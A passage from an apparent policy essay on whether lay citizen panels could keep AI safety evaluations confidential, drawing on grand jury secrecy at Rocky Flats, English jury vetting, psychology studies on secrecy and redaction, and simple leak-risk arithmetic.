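| Lay member of an FDA committee | Trade secrets and confidential company data | While the information remains confidential | Removal, and up to a year in prison |
| Lay member of a NICE committee | Data supplied in confidence | Until the information becomes public | Removal, or a legal claim for breach of confidence |

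Committee members read the same kind of material as a citizen panel would, but they apply or accept a nomination and usually serve for several years. They therefore have a seat that they wanted and could lose. A panel could ask its members to sign a similar agreement, but unless a statute made breaking it a crime, the organisers could sue a member who leaked but could not have her prosecuted for breaking it.

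### A grand jury at a nuclear weapons plant

The Rocky Flats plant near Denver made plutonium parts for nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy owned it, and Rockwell International ran it. In June 1989 about 75 federal agents raided the plant because they suspected officials and employees of dumping hazardous waste into streams and altering documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989). On 1 August Judge Sherman Finesilver swore in 23 grand jurors to decide whether anyone there had committed a crime.

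The jurors promised not to disclose any witness's testimony, anything a fellow juror said, or how any of them voted. Finesilver told them not to discuss the case with their families, friends or the press, and that their proceedings "must remain secret permanently" unless the court decided otherwise. He also gave them a copy of the secrecy rule, which warns that a knowing breach may be contempt of court. The jurors could hardly have misunderstood what they had promised, given these instructions, which he later quoted in Finesilver (1993), *In Re Grand Jury Proceedings*.

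The Rocky Flats grand jurors met for a week each month over two years, heard 110 witnesses and saw more than 2,000 exhibits. The foreman, Wes McKinley, was a cattle rancher. Shirley Kyle had to close her hairdressing salon because she was away so often. Ken Peck was a lawyer who had criticised the plant, but the others had no particular views about it when they started. The fullest account of the grand jury's work is the Los Angeles Times' *Showdown at Rocky Flats* (1993).

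By August 1991 the jurors wanted to charge five Rockwell managers and three Department of Energy managers, along with Rockwell and the company that had taken over the plant. They also wanted to publish a report criticising the regulators and calling for the plant to close. They did not know that prosecutors had been negotiating a plea bargain with Rockwell for nine months.

In November the US attorney, Mike Norton, told the grand jurors that the Justice Department believed the law did not allow a report in this case. The proposed settlement would not charge any individuals, and he would not sign any indictments. Federal grand jurors cannot override such a refusal, because an indictment has no legal force without a prosecutor's signature.

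Ken Fimberg, one of Norton's prosecutors, had warned the department that the jurors would write a report whether it wanted one or not, and that it would do better to help them. The department refused, so the jurors wrote the report themselves on Peck's computer, and 19 of the 23 signed it in February 1992. They gave it to Finesilver on 24 March, the day he discharged them. Two days later Rockwell agreed to plead guilty to ten environmental crimes and pay $18.5 million.

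### The leak and the judge's response

Finesilver sealed the report on 25 September 1992. Five days later the Denver weekly Westword published a cover story about the grand jury, with excerpts from a version of the report dated 24 January that the jurors had never submitted to the court. Such an extensive article so soon after the sealing suggests that someone may already have been talking to the reporter, although Finesilver thought the jurors' contacts with outsiders probably came in the weeks after his order.

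Accounts differ on how many jurors took part. Westword's *Gag Reflex* (1997) said that more than half had confirmed its story. The Los Angeles Times reported only that one or more had apparently talked to reporters. Finesilver assumed that jurors were involved but did not formally decide the question.

He was angry, and in October he urged the Justice Department to appoint a special prosecutor to investigate the leak. In November, fifteen of the jurors met in Peck's office to decide what to do. Some were furious about the leak, while others said they could not have done it themselves but admired whoever had. Twelve jurors (fourteen, by Westword's count) then signed an open letter asking President-elect Bill Clinton for a special prosecutor to investigate the Justice Department rather than the leak. McKinley read it to about 30 reporters on the courthouse steps.

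In the published version of his ruling, dated 29 January 1993, Finesilver explained why he would not release the whole report. It accused identifiable people who would have no trial in which to answer, relied on rumour, and drew conclusions that the evidence did not support. He added that the leak was another reason not to release it, because a breach of secrecy could not go unchallenged "no matter how noble the purpose". He argued that if jurors could publish whatever they thought important, witnesses in future investigations would be less willing to speak honestly.

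The judge did think the public should know more about the plant. On 26 January 1993 he released an edited version of the report along with the government's reply to each allegation. The edited version left out the names of the eight people the jurors had wanted to charge. In the Los Angeles Times's view, he and the prosecutors had given way to public pressure. If that is right, the jurors who leaked got some of what they wanted, despite his warning that a leak would make release less likely.

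### Fourteen years to get a hearing

Eighteen of the jurors later tried a lawful route, asking the court in August 1996 to lift their duty of secrecy so that they could describe what they regarded as misconduct by prosecutors. Several of them testified at a closed hearing in 1997, but nothing more happened in the case for over five years. In 2004 a new judge decided that he had no jurisdiction because he thought the jurors were asking only for an advisory opinion.

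The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, reversed that decision in 2006. In Hartz, *In re: Special Grand Jury 89-2*, the court held that the jurors had a genuine interest in saying what they knew and that a judge had to consider their request. But it also held that grand jury secrecy covers conversations between jurors and prosecutors as well as witness testimony, and those conversations were what these jurors most wanted to talk about. The court did not decide whether judges may ever release grand jury material for reasons not listed in the secrecy rule. It sent the case back to the lower court, so the jurors still did not have permission to speak fourteen years after their discharge.

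In December 1992 the Justice Department told the jurors that they were under investigation for the leak. Their lawyer, Jonathan Turley, would not let the FBI interview them. A congressional subcommittee that had studied the plea bargain said it would be "ironic and outrageous" to pursue the jurors harder than Rockwell. Probably nobody was ever punished. The appeals court's detailed history of the dispute mentions no charge against a juror, and Westword's *Will the Rocky Flats Grand Jury Files Finally Be Opened?* (2019) mentions only threats of contempt. McKinley co-wrote a book about the case, which Democracy Now! discussed in 2004.

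In 2019 the Justice Department admitted that it had lost track of more than 60 boxes of the Rocky Flats grand jury's documents, according to CBS News' *U.S. Can't Find Files On Investigation Into Rocky Flats Nuclear Weapons Plant*. The following March a judge gave the department 60 days to report whether it still had the files, according to Lexis Legal News' *Judge orders government to file report about possession of grand jury documents* (2020). A comparison of jurors with officials should count failures like this one, even though losing documents is not the same as leaking them.

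### Did the jurors see military secrets?

It is unclear whether the grand jury saw any classified information. Federal agents had seized the records of a plant that made parts for nuclear bombs, and some of those records may well have been classified. But the grounds the appeals court quoted for editing the jury's report were accusations against identifiable people, legal argument, unsupported conclusions, and comments on nuclear policy that went beyond the jury's task. They did not include classification. The Alliance of Nuclear Workers Advocacy Groups' *Petition for Disclosure of Certain Documents Provided to Special Federal Grand Jury* (2019), which asked a court to open the files, described them as "public and business documents", although the groups that filed it had an interest in making them sound harmless.

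The excerpts that became public were mainly about pollution and official misconduct. According to the Los Angeles Times, the edited report contained no obvious bombshells, and one juror said there were "no smoking guns out there." Rocky Flats is therefore good evidence that ordinary citizens will sometimes break a solemn promise of secrecy, but not that they would reveal how to build a weapon. The jurors thought the public had a right to know that its drinking water might be at risk, and they had no comparable reason to publish a bomb design. The legislators who leaked openly similarly thought that voters should know what their government had done.

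The known leak came after the jurors had worked for more than two years, reached a conclusion and found that officials would neither act on it nor let them explain it. A citizen panel could be in the same position if it decided that an AI model was unsafe and the company released the model anyway while the panel's report stayed secret. Its members would then have a motive to leak that they did not have when they signed the agreement.

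A better procedure might have prevented the leak. Finesilver insisted that the jurors could have written a report fit for release. Some of them replied that they were not lawyers and that the government had refused to help them write such a report. A panel would have less reason to go to a newspaper if it had its own lawyer and a promise that some version of its findings would be published by a fixed date. The promise would not satisfy a member who thought the edited version hid the most important fact.

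### English jurors and the Incedal trial

English courts have punished jurors for talking, although the best-known cases did not involve state secrets. In 2009 the High Court fined a jury foreman, Michael Seckerson, £500 for telling The Times how his jury had voted and reasoned in a manslaughter case, and fined the newspaper £15,000. In 2011 another juror, Joanne Fraill, went to prison for eight months. She had used Facebook to contact a defendant whom the jury had acquitted, and discussed the deliberations with her while the jury was still considering charges against other defendants.

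The two leaks had different causes. Seckerson disagreed with the verdict and wanted to say so in public. Fraill sympathised with the defendant and seems to have acted on impulse. A fair procedure might have reassured someone like Seckerson but would probably not have stopped Fraill. A clear warning, repeated often, might have had more effect on her.

The London trial of Erol Incedal came much closer to the problem of showing secrets to lay people. Prosecutors accused him of preparing for an act of terrorism and at first wanted the whole trial held in secret. In 2014 the Court of Appeal refused, but allowed the court to hear much of the evidence in private. Some sessions were open to everyone, some were open to a small group of approved journalists who could not report them, and the rest excluded the press altogether. The jury heard all the evidence presented at trial, including evidence that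 the journalists could not hear.

The judge warned jurors that they could go to prison if they revealed what they heard in the private sessions. This went beyond the ordinary English rule, which keeps deliberations secret but not evidence. The first jury convicted Incedal of possessing a bomb-making document but could not agree on the more serious charge, and a second jury acquitted him of it in 2015. The next year the Court of Appeal refused to let the media report the evidence that the two juries of twelve had heard in private.

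The acquittal must have made it harder for the jurors to stay silent. People who followed the case wanted to know why the jury had cleared a man whom prosecutors considered dangerous, and the jurors could not explain it by describing the secret evidence. The British government accepted that risk when it went ahead with a jury trial. But we cannot tell from the case how well the jurors kept their promise, because a juror could have told her husband everything without anyone else finding out.

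### How often jurors ignore instructions

Surveys can detect some misconduct that never reaches a court. Cheryl Thomas, a law professor at University College London, questioned 668 jurors after the verdicts in 62 cases for *Are Juries Fair?* (2010), a study published by the Ministry of Justice. In high-profile cases, 12 percent of jurors admitted looking on the internet for information about their case, compared with 5 percent in ordinary cases. The true rates may be higher, because jurors were admitting to something the judge had forbidden.

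These figures are a reason not to assume that jurors always follow instructions, but they don't measure how often jurors leak secrets. Looking up a defendant's name takes a few seconds, and a juror may think it will help her reach the right verdict. Telling a reporter about a secret exhibit takes more effort and feels more serious. But the temptation to look something up mostly ends with the trial, while a juror can let a secret slip for the rest of her life.

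Researchers could survey former jurors and ask them more directly whether they had told anyone about evidence a judge had ordered them to keep secret. The answers would have to be anonymous, and the researchers would need some assurance that they could not be forced to identify respondents. Even then, jurors who had leaked a classified exhibit might not take part.

### Why a clean record would prove little

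If no American juror had ever leaked a classified exhibit, that would be only somewhat reassuring, because few jurors have seen one.

If courts had shown classified exhibits to 12 jurors and four alternates in each of 20 trials, 320 people would have seen them. If none had leaked, that record would rule out a high leak rate, but at the usual level of statistical confidence it would still be compatible with a rate of nearly one in a hundred. Even if each person had a 0.9 percent chance of leaking, there would be about a 5 percent chance that all 320 stayed silent.

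This calculation also holds only if every leak comes to light, which is unlikely. A foreign intelligence service that learned something from a juror would keep quiet about it. An agency that discovered the leak might do the same, since a prosecution would confirm that the information was genuine. Leaks to newspapers are the easiest to notice and may be a small share of the total.

The same problem affects comparisons with people who hold security clearances. They far outnumber jurors in classified trials, and many handle secrets every day for years, so a longer list of cleared leakers would not show that a cleared person is more likely to leak than a juror. A fair comparison would have to account for how many people saw secrets, how many secrets they saw and for how long.

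### The arithmetic of a group

A simple formula gives the risk of a leak from a group. Call the chance that any one member leaks *p*. The chance that this member stays silent is then 1 − *p*. If members act independently, the chance that all *n* of them stay silent is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, and the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each of a panel's 24 members has a 1 percent chance of leaking, the chance that everyone stays silent is 0.99 to the power of 24, or about 79 percent, so the chance of at least one leak is about 21 percent.

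| People who know | Each has a 0.1% chance of leaking | Each has a 1% chance | Each has a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.2% | 11% | 46% |
| 24 | 2.4% | 21% | 71% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 39% | 92% |

Halving a panel from 24 to 12 roughly halves the risk of a leak when *p* is small. Cutting each member's risk from 1 percent to 0.1 percent has a much larger effect, lowering the risk for a panel of 24 from 21 percent to 2.4 percent. If organisers can make members much more careful, that would therefore reduce the risk more than halving the panel, which would also make it less representative. But nobody knows the right value of *p* for citizen panels, and the table shows how much the risk depends on it.

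The formula also leaves out everyone else who knows the secret. Suppose that 200 people at an AI company and in government have read an evaluation, and that each has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking it. The chance that at least one of them leaks it is already 18 percent. Adding 24 equally careful panel members raises the chance of a leak to 20 percent. If the panel members are ten times as likely to leak as the staff, the chance rises to 36 percent. A company that objects to the panel because someone will leak should say how many of its employees have access.

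The formula's least realistic assumption is that each person decides independently whether to talk. If 23 grand jurors each had an independent 1 percent chance of talking, the chance that 12 or more would talk would be about one in a billion billion. At 10 percent each, it would be about one in two million. Westword's claim that more than half the Rocky Flats jurors confirmed its story may be exaggerated, but if it is roughly true, the jurors were not acting independently. They had spent years together, shared a grievance and could see that others were willing to speak.

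Shared grievances can concentrate the risk of leaks in a few panels, which the average risk per member doesn't show. Suppose that nine panels in ten are content with how officials treat them, and none of their members ever leaks. Members of the tenth panel are angry, and each has a 10 percent chance of leaking. The average member across all the panels still has a 1 percent chance, but the chance of a leak from a panel picked at random is about 9 percent, rather than the 21 percent it would be if the risk were spread evenly. On the angry panel it is 92 percent. Treating members fairly after they report could therefore matter more than checking beforehand which of them have unpaid debts.

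The formula also doesn't measure how much harm a leak does. A panel member might tell her sister that an AI model failed a safety test, which could embarrass the company and might even serve the public. Or she might repeat the instructions that made it fail, which could help someone misuse the model. The formula counts either as one leak. Whether a 2 percent or a 20 percent risk is acceptable depends on which kind of information the members have.

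## Whether secrecy changes how lay people judge evidence

A panel whose members never leak could still decide badly if secrecy changes how they read the evidence. Suppose jurors have to decide whether a contractor knew a cable would fail, and the main exhibit is an engineer's report stamped SECRET. One juror trusts the report more because of the stamp. Another loses track because witnesses have to call the cable "Item F" and half a page is blacked out. A third doesn't know what a load test measures, and would have had the same problem in open court.

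The judge could help the first juror by removing the stamp and the second by allowing fewer codes, but the third needs someone to explain load tests. Blaming secrecy for all three mistakes would exaggerate its effect, because jurors also misunderstand technical evidence in fully public trials.

### The secrecy heuristic

In *The Secrecy Heuristic*, Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014) ran three experiments on American foreign policy to test whether information seems better simply because it is labelled secret. The heuristic, or rule of thumb, is to treat secrecy as a sign of quality.

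For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 97 Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant played a State Department adviser and rated, on a five-point scale, whether the United States should support each of four foreign politicians. They read one favourable and one unfavourable fact about each politician, for instance that he had handled a border dispute well but seemed to be a crook. The researchers told some participants that the unfavourable facts were classified and the favourable ones public, and told the others the reverse. Support averaged 2.53 among participants told that the unfavourable facts were classified and 3.01 among the others, according to a magazine article, *How secrecy can distort data* (2013).

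*Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* (Richey 2013) reports the second experiment, in which 56 students read two real policy papers from 1995 on whether to stop Belarus selling fighter jets to Peru. The State Department's paper favoured intervening and the National Security Council's opposed it. Each student was told that one paper had been classified and the other had always been public, but the labels were assigned at random. On average, students rated the papers' quality 7.46 out of 11 when they were labelled secret and 6.93 when they were labelled public.

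The magazine article gives a larger gap for the National Security Council's paper alone, 8 against 6.89. If the two groups of students were about the same size, the State Department's paper must have scored roughly 7 with either label. The label may therefore have helped only the National Security Council's paper, though with 56 students this could easily be chance.

Participants in the third experiment read a 1978 memo about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. Those who believed it had been secret considered it more accurate and useful, and thought the officials who relied on it had acted more wisely, according to the researchers' own account in The New York Times, *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?* This is the most worrying result for a citizen panel, whose members might think better of a company's decision to release an AI model because the company relied on confidential tests.

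The effects in the first two experiments were modest, about half a point on each scale. Participants read alone, with no lawyer or opposing witness to challenge the documents, and nothing depended on their answers. A label might affect jurors less, because they have much more information to consider, or more, because they see the safe, hear the judge's warning and know that the secret is real.

One commenter on Richey's post objected that preferring secret information is a bias only if secret information is less likely to be correct. Another replied that participants had rated identical information differently. Both have a point. The secrecy label may be a reasonable clue for someone who knows nothing else about a document, although it is less reliable if officials classify too much. A juror who can read the whole document and hear witnesses argue about it needs the label less.

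Organisers could give panel members a better guide to the quality of evidence than a secrecy stamp. Intelligence services grade the reliability of a source separately from the credibility of what it reports. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments*, studied how 74 analysts and 175 non-experts judged information that varied on both. If someone independent gave a panel such grades, its members might rely less on the stamp.

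### Redactions and suspicion

Redactions seem to have the opposite effect. Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues (2016), in *Classified or Coverup?*, ran two experiments about TWA Flight 800, an airliner that exploded off New York in 1996. Some people believe the government covered up the real cause. Participants who saw official documents with apparent redactions believed this more than those who saw the same documents without them.

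In a study by Dartmouth researchers, people who saw unredacted documents became less inclined to believe a conspiracy theory than people who saw no documents, while redacted documents had a smaller effect or none. The redactions mainly stopped the documents from reassuring people. Dartmouth (2016) overstated this result when it announced that redacted documents may fuel conspiracy theories.

Jurors might therefore trust a secret document too much if they can read all of it, and too little if they can see that officials have blacked out parts. A summary in ordinary sentences, like the admissions in Salah's trial, has no visible gaps. This is only partly an advantage, because some suspicion of an edited document is sensible.

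People's reactions also depend on the reason for secrecy. *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* found that people generally disliked secret talks between governments, but were more willing to accept them if the talks involved sensitive information than if the government wanted to avoid criticism at home. Kara-Yakoubian (2024), in *Forbidden knowledge claims polarize beliefs and critical thinking across political lines*, describes research in which claims of censorship affected liberals and conservatives differently. If secrecy makes some panel members more trusting and others more suspicious, an average could show no effect even though the panel had become more divided.

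All these studies measured opinions, not verdicts. Few mock-jury experiments have tested redacted exhibits, anonymous witnesses or closed courtrooms. The nearest comparison may be research on children who testify from behind a screen. In a 1994 study by David Ross and colleagues, 300 students watched a simulated abuse trial in which the child testified in open court, behind a screen or by video. The students who watched the full trial were about equally likely to convict in all three versions, so the screen did not seem to make them assume guilt. But jurors learn from a screen only that the court wants to protect a child. In an espionage trial, they may treat the court's precautions as evidence on the very question they have to decide.

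### A warning that gives away the answer

The defence made this argument in Rosen, where the jury would have had to decide how sensitive the information was. *Judge denies attempt to shield evidence in espionage trial* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2007) reports the defence's claim that giving jurors headphones and a code sheet would show them that the information was sensitive.

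Ellis agreed, and for the same reason he objected to warning jurors to guard the information. He accepted that this warning did not flatly contradict an instruction that the jury should decide the information's status. But he thought most jurors could not reconcile the two, and that the precautions they saw would influence them more than anything the judge said.

The usual reply is that the judge can give a neutral instruction. The judge could say that the court takes the same precautions with everything the government has classified, including documents that may turn out to be harmless, so the precautions are not evidence for either side. The instruction in Salah's trial similarly left jurors to decide how much weight the government's admissions deserved.

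Research on comparable instructions is not very encouraging. In a Chicago experiment that Dale Broeder described in 1959, mock juries heard a case about a car accident. They awarded an average of $33,000 when the driver said he had no insurance and $37,000 when he said he was insured. When he said he was insured and the judge told jurors to ignore it, the average rose to $46,000. The instruction may have drawn jurors' attention to the insurance.

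A 2006 review by Nancy Steblay and colleagues combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants. It found that instructions to disregard inadmissible evidence did not fully remove its influence, but could work better when the judge gave a reason. A judge in a secrecy case should therefore explain why the court is taking precautions. The comparison is imperfect because people may find it harder to ignore a fact they have heard than to avoid drawing conclusions from a procedure.

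The signalling argument is strongest in Espionage Act cases, where jurors may count a classification marking twice, once as evidence, which it may legitimately be, and again because of the safe and the headphones. The problem hardly arose in Salah's trial because the jury did not have to decide how sensitive anything was. A citizen panel would face it most directly if members were asked whether an AI test result was too dangerous to publish and then saw the result in a guarded room.

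### How well jurors follow difficult evidence

Judges have predicted that codes will confuse jurors, but the published rulings contain no measurements of whether they do. In 1990 the Fourth Circuit upheld a trial judge's refusal to use a key card in the prosecution of Joseph Fernandez, a former CIA officer, partly because the card might "confuse or distract the jury". In Rosen, the prosecutors used different codes in their redacted transcripts from the ones they proposed for witnesses discussing the same events. They also blacked out parts of some transcripts while planning to play the full recordings in open court. If lawyers who had worked with the material for months made these mistakes, jurors hearing the codes for the first time would probably struggle too.

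Jurors can have difficulty even when no codes are used. In *Are Juries Fair?*, Cheryl Thomas also tested how well 797 jurors understood a judge's spoken directions on the law. Only 31 percent fully understood the legal questions in the terms the judge had used. With a written summary, this rose to 48 percent, still less than half.

In a study of scientific evidence, Valerie Hans and colleagues showed 480 people from a Delaware jury pool a video of a robbery trial in which two experts disagreed about mitochondrial DNA, a type often recovered from hair. The participants then deliberated in 60 juries of eight. Some could take notes or ask questions, and some received a checklist of the DNA issues or a notebook with the experts' slides and a glossary. The checklist and the notebook modestly improved understanding, while taking notes or asking questions alone made little difference.

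Experiments in real courtrooms are rarer than mock trials. Larry Heuer and Steven Penrod (1994) studied 160 trials in 33 states, randomly assigning whether jurors could take notes or ask questions. Jurors who could ask questions felt better informed, though this does not show that they understood the evidence better. Taking notes did little to help jurors remember the evidence, but it did not distract them. The study avoids a weakness of mock trials because its jurors were deciding real cases.

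Teaching jurors the relevant law before they hear evidence can help them use that evidence. In a 1993 experiment by Lynne ForsterLee and colleagues, mock jurors who were taught the law before the testimony were better at telling who deserved more compensation and who deserved less. The benefit was smaller when the testimony was highly technical.

Teaching can also make people more doubtful without making them more discerning. New Jersey requires judges to tell jurors what research has found about the reliability of eyewitnesses. David Yokum, Athan Papailiou and Christopher Robertson tested this instruction with a filmed trial about a robbery and murder at a convenience store (KCUR 2016). They report in their paper that 335 mock jurors took part, and that the odds of a conviction were about two and a half times as high with a standard instruction as with New Jersey's. But New Jersey's instruction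 reduced trust in strong and weak identifications equally. A citizen panel that spent its first morning learning about the flaws of AI evaluations might similarly come to distrust good tests as much as bad ones.

### What panels learn, and how secrecy could hinder it

Citizen panels usually have more time to learn than jurors do. In 2017 South Korea's government asked a randomly selected group whether to finish two nuclear reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6. The 471 people who completed the process studied the subject for about a month and then met for three days. Their average score on a quiz of eight factual questions rose from about three to six. About 60 percent voted to finish the reactors, and the government followed their recommendation.

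The quiz shows that ordinary people can learn technical facts in a few weeks, at least when they have agreed to take part. It does not measure how well they could judge a disputed engineering claim, which is closer to what a panel reviewing an AI safety case would have to do.

The Korean participants also had reading material and online lectures they could study at home. A panel reviewing classified evidence could not take its files home, and members might have to leave their notes behind or take none. Those limits could make difficult evidence harder to understand even if the secret label had no effect. Organisers could partly offset them by locking members' notes in a safe between sessions and giving members more hours in the reading room, though the panel would have to meet for longer.

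## What security vetting does to a random selection

Secrecy can also change who sits on a panel. A lottery gives everyone on the list an equal chance, which is much of the reason a citizen panel can claim to represent the public. Vetting then removes some of the people the lottery picked, and it is more likely to remove some kinds of people than others. American clearance rules exclude most non-citizens and treat relatives abroad, debt, drug use and some political loyalties as causes for concern.

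Suppose a lottery picks a nurse in Chicago whose parents live in Shanghai. An adjudicator might reasonably worry that Chinese officials could pressure her through them. But if adjudicators refuse most people in her position, a panel on advanced AI will have almost nobody with close family in China, even though its recommendations may well affect relations with China.

American courts avoid this problem by not vetting jurors. England vets jurors in a few trials, so its experience is the fullest test of how vetting affects a random selection.

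### The ABC trial

In February 1977 police arrested the journalists Crispin Aubrey and Duncan Campbell and a former soldier, John Berry, after they met at Berry's flat to discuss GCHQ, the government's eavesdropping agency. Prosecutors charged them under the Official Secrets Act, and the case became known as the ABC trial after their surnames. The University of Warwick's *The ABC Trial* says prosecutors had never before used section 1 of the Act against people who were not spies.

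During the ABC trial in 1978, it came out by accident that the prosecution had been checking the names on the jury list against official records (Berlins, 1979, in the Spectator). The defence also discovered that the foreman was a former officer in the SAS, an army special forces regiment, and that two other jurors had signed the Official Secrets Act, according to Past Tense's *This week in London secret history, 1977* (2018). The judge discharged the jury and restarted the trial with a new one. In November, all three defendants received non-custodial sentences (Learning on Screen, *ABC trial verdict*, 1978).

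A search for disloyal jurors was unlikely to remove the three with official connections. If vetting removes people the state distrusts and keeps people who have worked for it, the jury will tend to be friendlier to the state than the public is, even if there is a good reason for each removal.

### The guidelines of 1978 and 1980

The Attorney General, Sam Silkin, responded to the uproar by publishing the guidelines that officials had been using for about four years. He published them during the second trial, and the judge, who had forbidden the press to mention the vetting, regarded the publication as contempt of court. The guidelines let the Director of Public Prosecutions (DPP), the head of the prosecution service, approve checks in cases involving "strong political motives", a term they did not define precisely. Silkin said that officials had vetted juries in 25 cases since 1975. In 14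 of them, 12 about the IRA and two about official secrets, they had consulted the files of the Special Branch, the police unit that dealt with political threats. In the other 11, which involved murder, armed robbery and international fraud, they had checked only criminal records. These figures come from State Research, a group that was highly critical of the security services and called jury vetting a political weapon.

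The next Attorney General, Michael Havers, tightened the guidelines in 1980. He told Parliament that nobody could search Special Branch files on jurors without his authority, which he would give only in terrorist cases and in security cases where the court was likely to hear evidence in private (Hansard, 1980).

Several MPs were not satisfied. Christopher Price thought that each revision risked eroding the tradition of a random jury, and asked for an annual report to Parliament. Jeffrey Thomas said that majority verdicts already dealt with the occasional unsuitable juror, and that fear of state snooping might put people off jury service. Earlier in the debate, Enoch Powell had asked why the rules should treat terrorist cases differently from other crimes. Havers answered with the example of a woman on the jury list for a terrorist trial who turned out to be the mistress of Michael X, an activist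 who had been hanged in the West Indies the week before. Her bereavement might well have left her unable to judge the case calmly, but a judge could have discovered it by asking jurors whether anything in their lives would make the case hard for them.

Havers also assured MPs that the checks would go no further than criminal records and Special Branch files. But in 1986 he admitted that the Security Service (MI5) had been checking jurors in official secrets cases all along, and that both sets of guidelines had left this out (Hansard (1986)). He said the omission was inadvertent and wrote to the MPs who had received misleading answers. Even if it was inadvertent, the published rules had been incomplete for more than seven years before his own department noticed, and nobody outside government could compare the rules with the practice.

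### How an authorised jury check works now

The current rules date from 2012. According to the Attorney General's *Jury vetting* (2012), an authorised check goes through these steps:

1. A chief police officer or prosecutor who thinks a check may be needed refers the case to the DPP. If the DPP considers it necessary and proportionate, he or she applies to the Attorney General.
2. The Attorney General decides personally. The case must either involve national security and evidence that the court will probably hear in private, or be a security or terrorist case in which a juror's extreme beliefs could prevent a fair trial.
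3. The police search their records, and the Security Service may search its own. Nobody may make wider enquiries, except to confirm the identity of a juror about whom the search has raised serious doubts.
4. The DPP receives the results, informs the Attorney General and decides what to tell the prosecution's barrister. The DPP also writes to the senior judge for the area to say that a check is taking place.
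5. The Attorney General decides whether the prosecution may ask a juror to "stand by", which means to step aside. The information must give strong reason to believe that the juror might be a security risk, be open to improper approaches or be biased.

This procedure is much lighter than an American security clearance. Jurors fill in no questionnaire about their debts and relatives, and nobody interviews their neighbours. The rules do not require their consent either.

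The prosecution can make a juror stand by without giving a reason or getting a judge's approval. Defendants had a similar right until Parliament abolished it in 1988. They can still challenge a juror "for cause", but they must produce some evidence at the time and the judge must find it good enough, according to *Jury Vetting*, the guidance from the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS). The defence can ask for help with information about jurors, but the request goes through the DPP to the Attorney General, the government minister who oversees the CPS. The system favours the prosecution, although the Court of Appeal found it constitutional in the *McCann* case.

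### Ten jurors in five reports

In February 1985 Havers told Parliament that the DPP had sent him five reports under the 1980 guidelines, which mentioned ten jurors. The Crown had challenged three of those jurors, and the defence had challenged one after the prosecution passed on what it knew (Hansard (1985)). He added that belonging to a particular political party or to the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament was not a ground for challenging a juror.

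In 1980 an MP had put the number of people sworn in as jurors at about 200,000 a year, so these removals made no difference to juries in general. They could still have affected the trials concerned, since a jury has only twelve members. Havers did not say how many people officials had checked or what they had found out about the three, so the figures can't show the refusal rate or whether the removals were fair. The DPP still has to keep a record of every juror removed, but the guidelines require a copy to go only to the Attorney General. They do not require Price's annual report to Parliament.

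### Lay judges and court-martial panels

Political parties nominate Swedish lay judges and local councils elect them for four years, so they are not chosen by lottery. They have real power. In an appeal court, two of them usually deliberate with three professional judges, as one lay judge explains in *Nämndemannen* (2023), the magazine of their national association, Nämndemännens Riksförbund.

Sweden's security law requires vetting for anyone who takes part in security-sensitive work, whether as an employee "or in some other way". That wording seems broad enough to include a lay judge in an espionage trial. *Säkerhetsprövning av domare* (Strömberg and Degerfeldt, 2019), the government's main study of the subject, covers only professional judges, but it shows what vetting would involve. Vetting assesses whether a person is loyal, reliable and free of weaknesses that others could exploit. An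 interview may cover money, family, friends, foreign travel and health. For many posts the Security Police also search criminal and other registers, sometimes including those on a spouse or partner, but only if the person being vetted consents. There is no separate right of appeal against a refusal.

Some Swedish courts have few vetted judges or none. The courts' administrative agency has therefore proposed sending all criminal cases that contain classified information to the Stockholm District Court (Domstolsverket's *Särskild forumregel för vissa säkerhetsmål*). This would make vetting easier to organise, but any lay judges in those cases would come from one city.

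In Norway, local councils elect a list of lay judges, and the court draws names from it at random for each case. The Norwegian Security Act exempts Supreme Court judges from vetting, but they sit without lay judges. Whether lay judges in the lower courts need clearance depends on the separate statutes for those courts. If they need it, the court has to draw only from the people on the list who are already cleared, or keep drawing until someone passes.

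In an American court-martial, the commander who convenes the trial has traditionally picked the panel members he considers best qualified by age, education, training, experience, length of service and judicial temperament. In 2022 Congress called for random selection among qualified personnel as far as practicable. The Chief Justice's exemption of jurors from security clearance does not extend to courts-martial, so a member would ordinarily need clearance to read a classified exhibit. This is not much of an obstacle in the armed forces, because many people there already have clearance. But a citizen panel drawn from Americans who already have clearance would be badly skewed, because it would consist largely of soldiers, officials and defence contractors.

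### A formula for the panel's make-up

The effect of vetting on a panel is easy to calculate if the rates are known. Let *p<sub>g</sub>* be a group's share of the population, and *r<sub>g</sub>* the proportion of its members who would get through every stage, which means answering the invitation, agreeing to an investigation and passing it. The group's expected share of the panel is:

*p<sub>g</sub>* *r<sub>g</sub>* ÷ (the sum of *p* × *r* over all groups)

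Vetting makes a random selection less representative only if pass rates differ between groups. If one person in a hundred passes in every group, the panel will still mirror the public, although the organisers will have to send many invitations.

Suppose that 20 percent of the population have close family abroad. All the rates in this table are assumptions.

| Stage | Rate for people with close family abroad | Rate for everyone else | Share of those remaining who have close family abroad |
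|---|---|---|---|
| Before the invitation | – | – | 20% |
| They answer the invitation | 4% | 5% | 16.7% |
| They agree to an investigation | 50% | 70% | 12.5% |
| They pass it | 80% | 98% | 10.4% |

None of the three stages looks disastrous alone, but together they almost halve the group's share. On a panel of 24, it would have two or three members instead of about five. In this example, the group loses more of its share when people decide whether to accept an investigation than when officials decide who has passed. English jurors don't make that first decision, because jury service is compulsory and the check does not require their consent. People invited to join a voluntary panel would have to make it, so the small number of removals in England is weak evidence that vetting would have little effect on a panel.

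Real refusal rates give an idea of how much vetting, the last stage, could change a panel. About 98 percent of American clearance cases end favourably. In the worst case, where all the refusals fall on a group that makes up 10 percent of the people vetted, that group's share drops to 8.2 percent, or two members of a panel of 24 instead of two or three. But the 98 percent figure comes from people whose employers expected them to pass. If 15 percent of a random sample failed, and all of them belonged to a group that makes up 30 percent of the population, that group's share would drop to 17.6 percent, or about four members instead of seven.

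### What quotas can and can't repair

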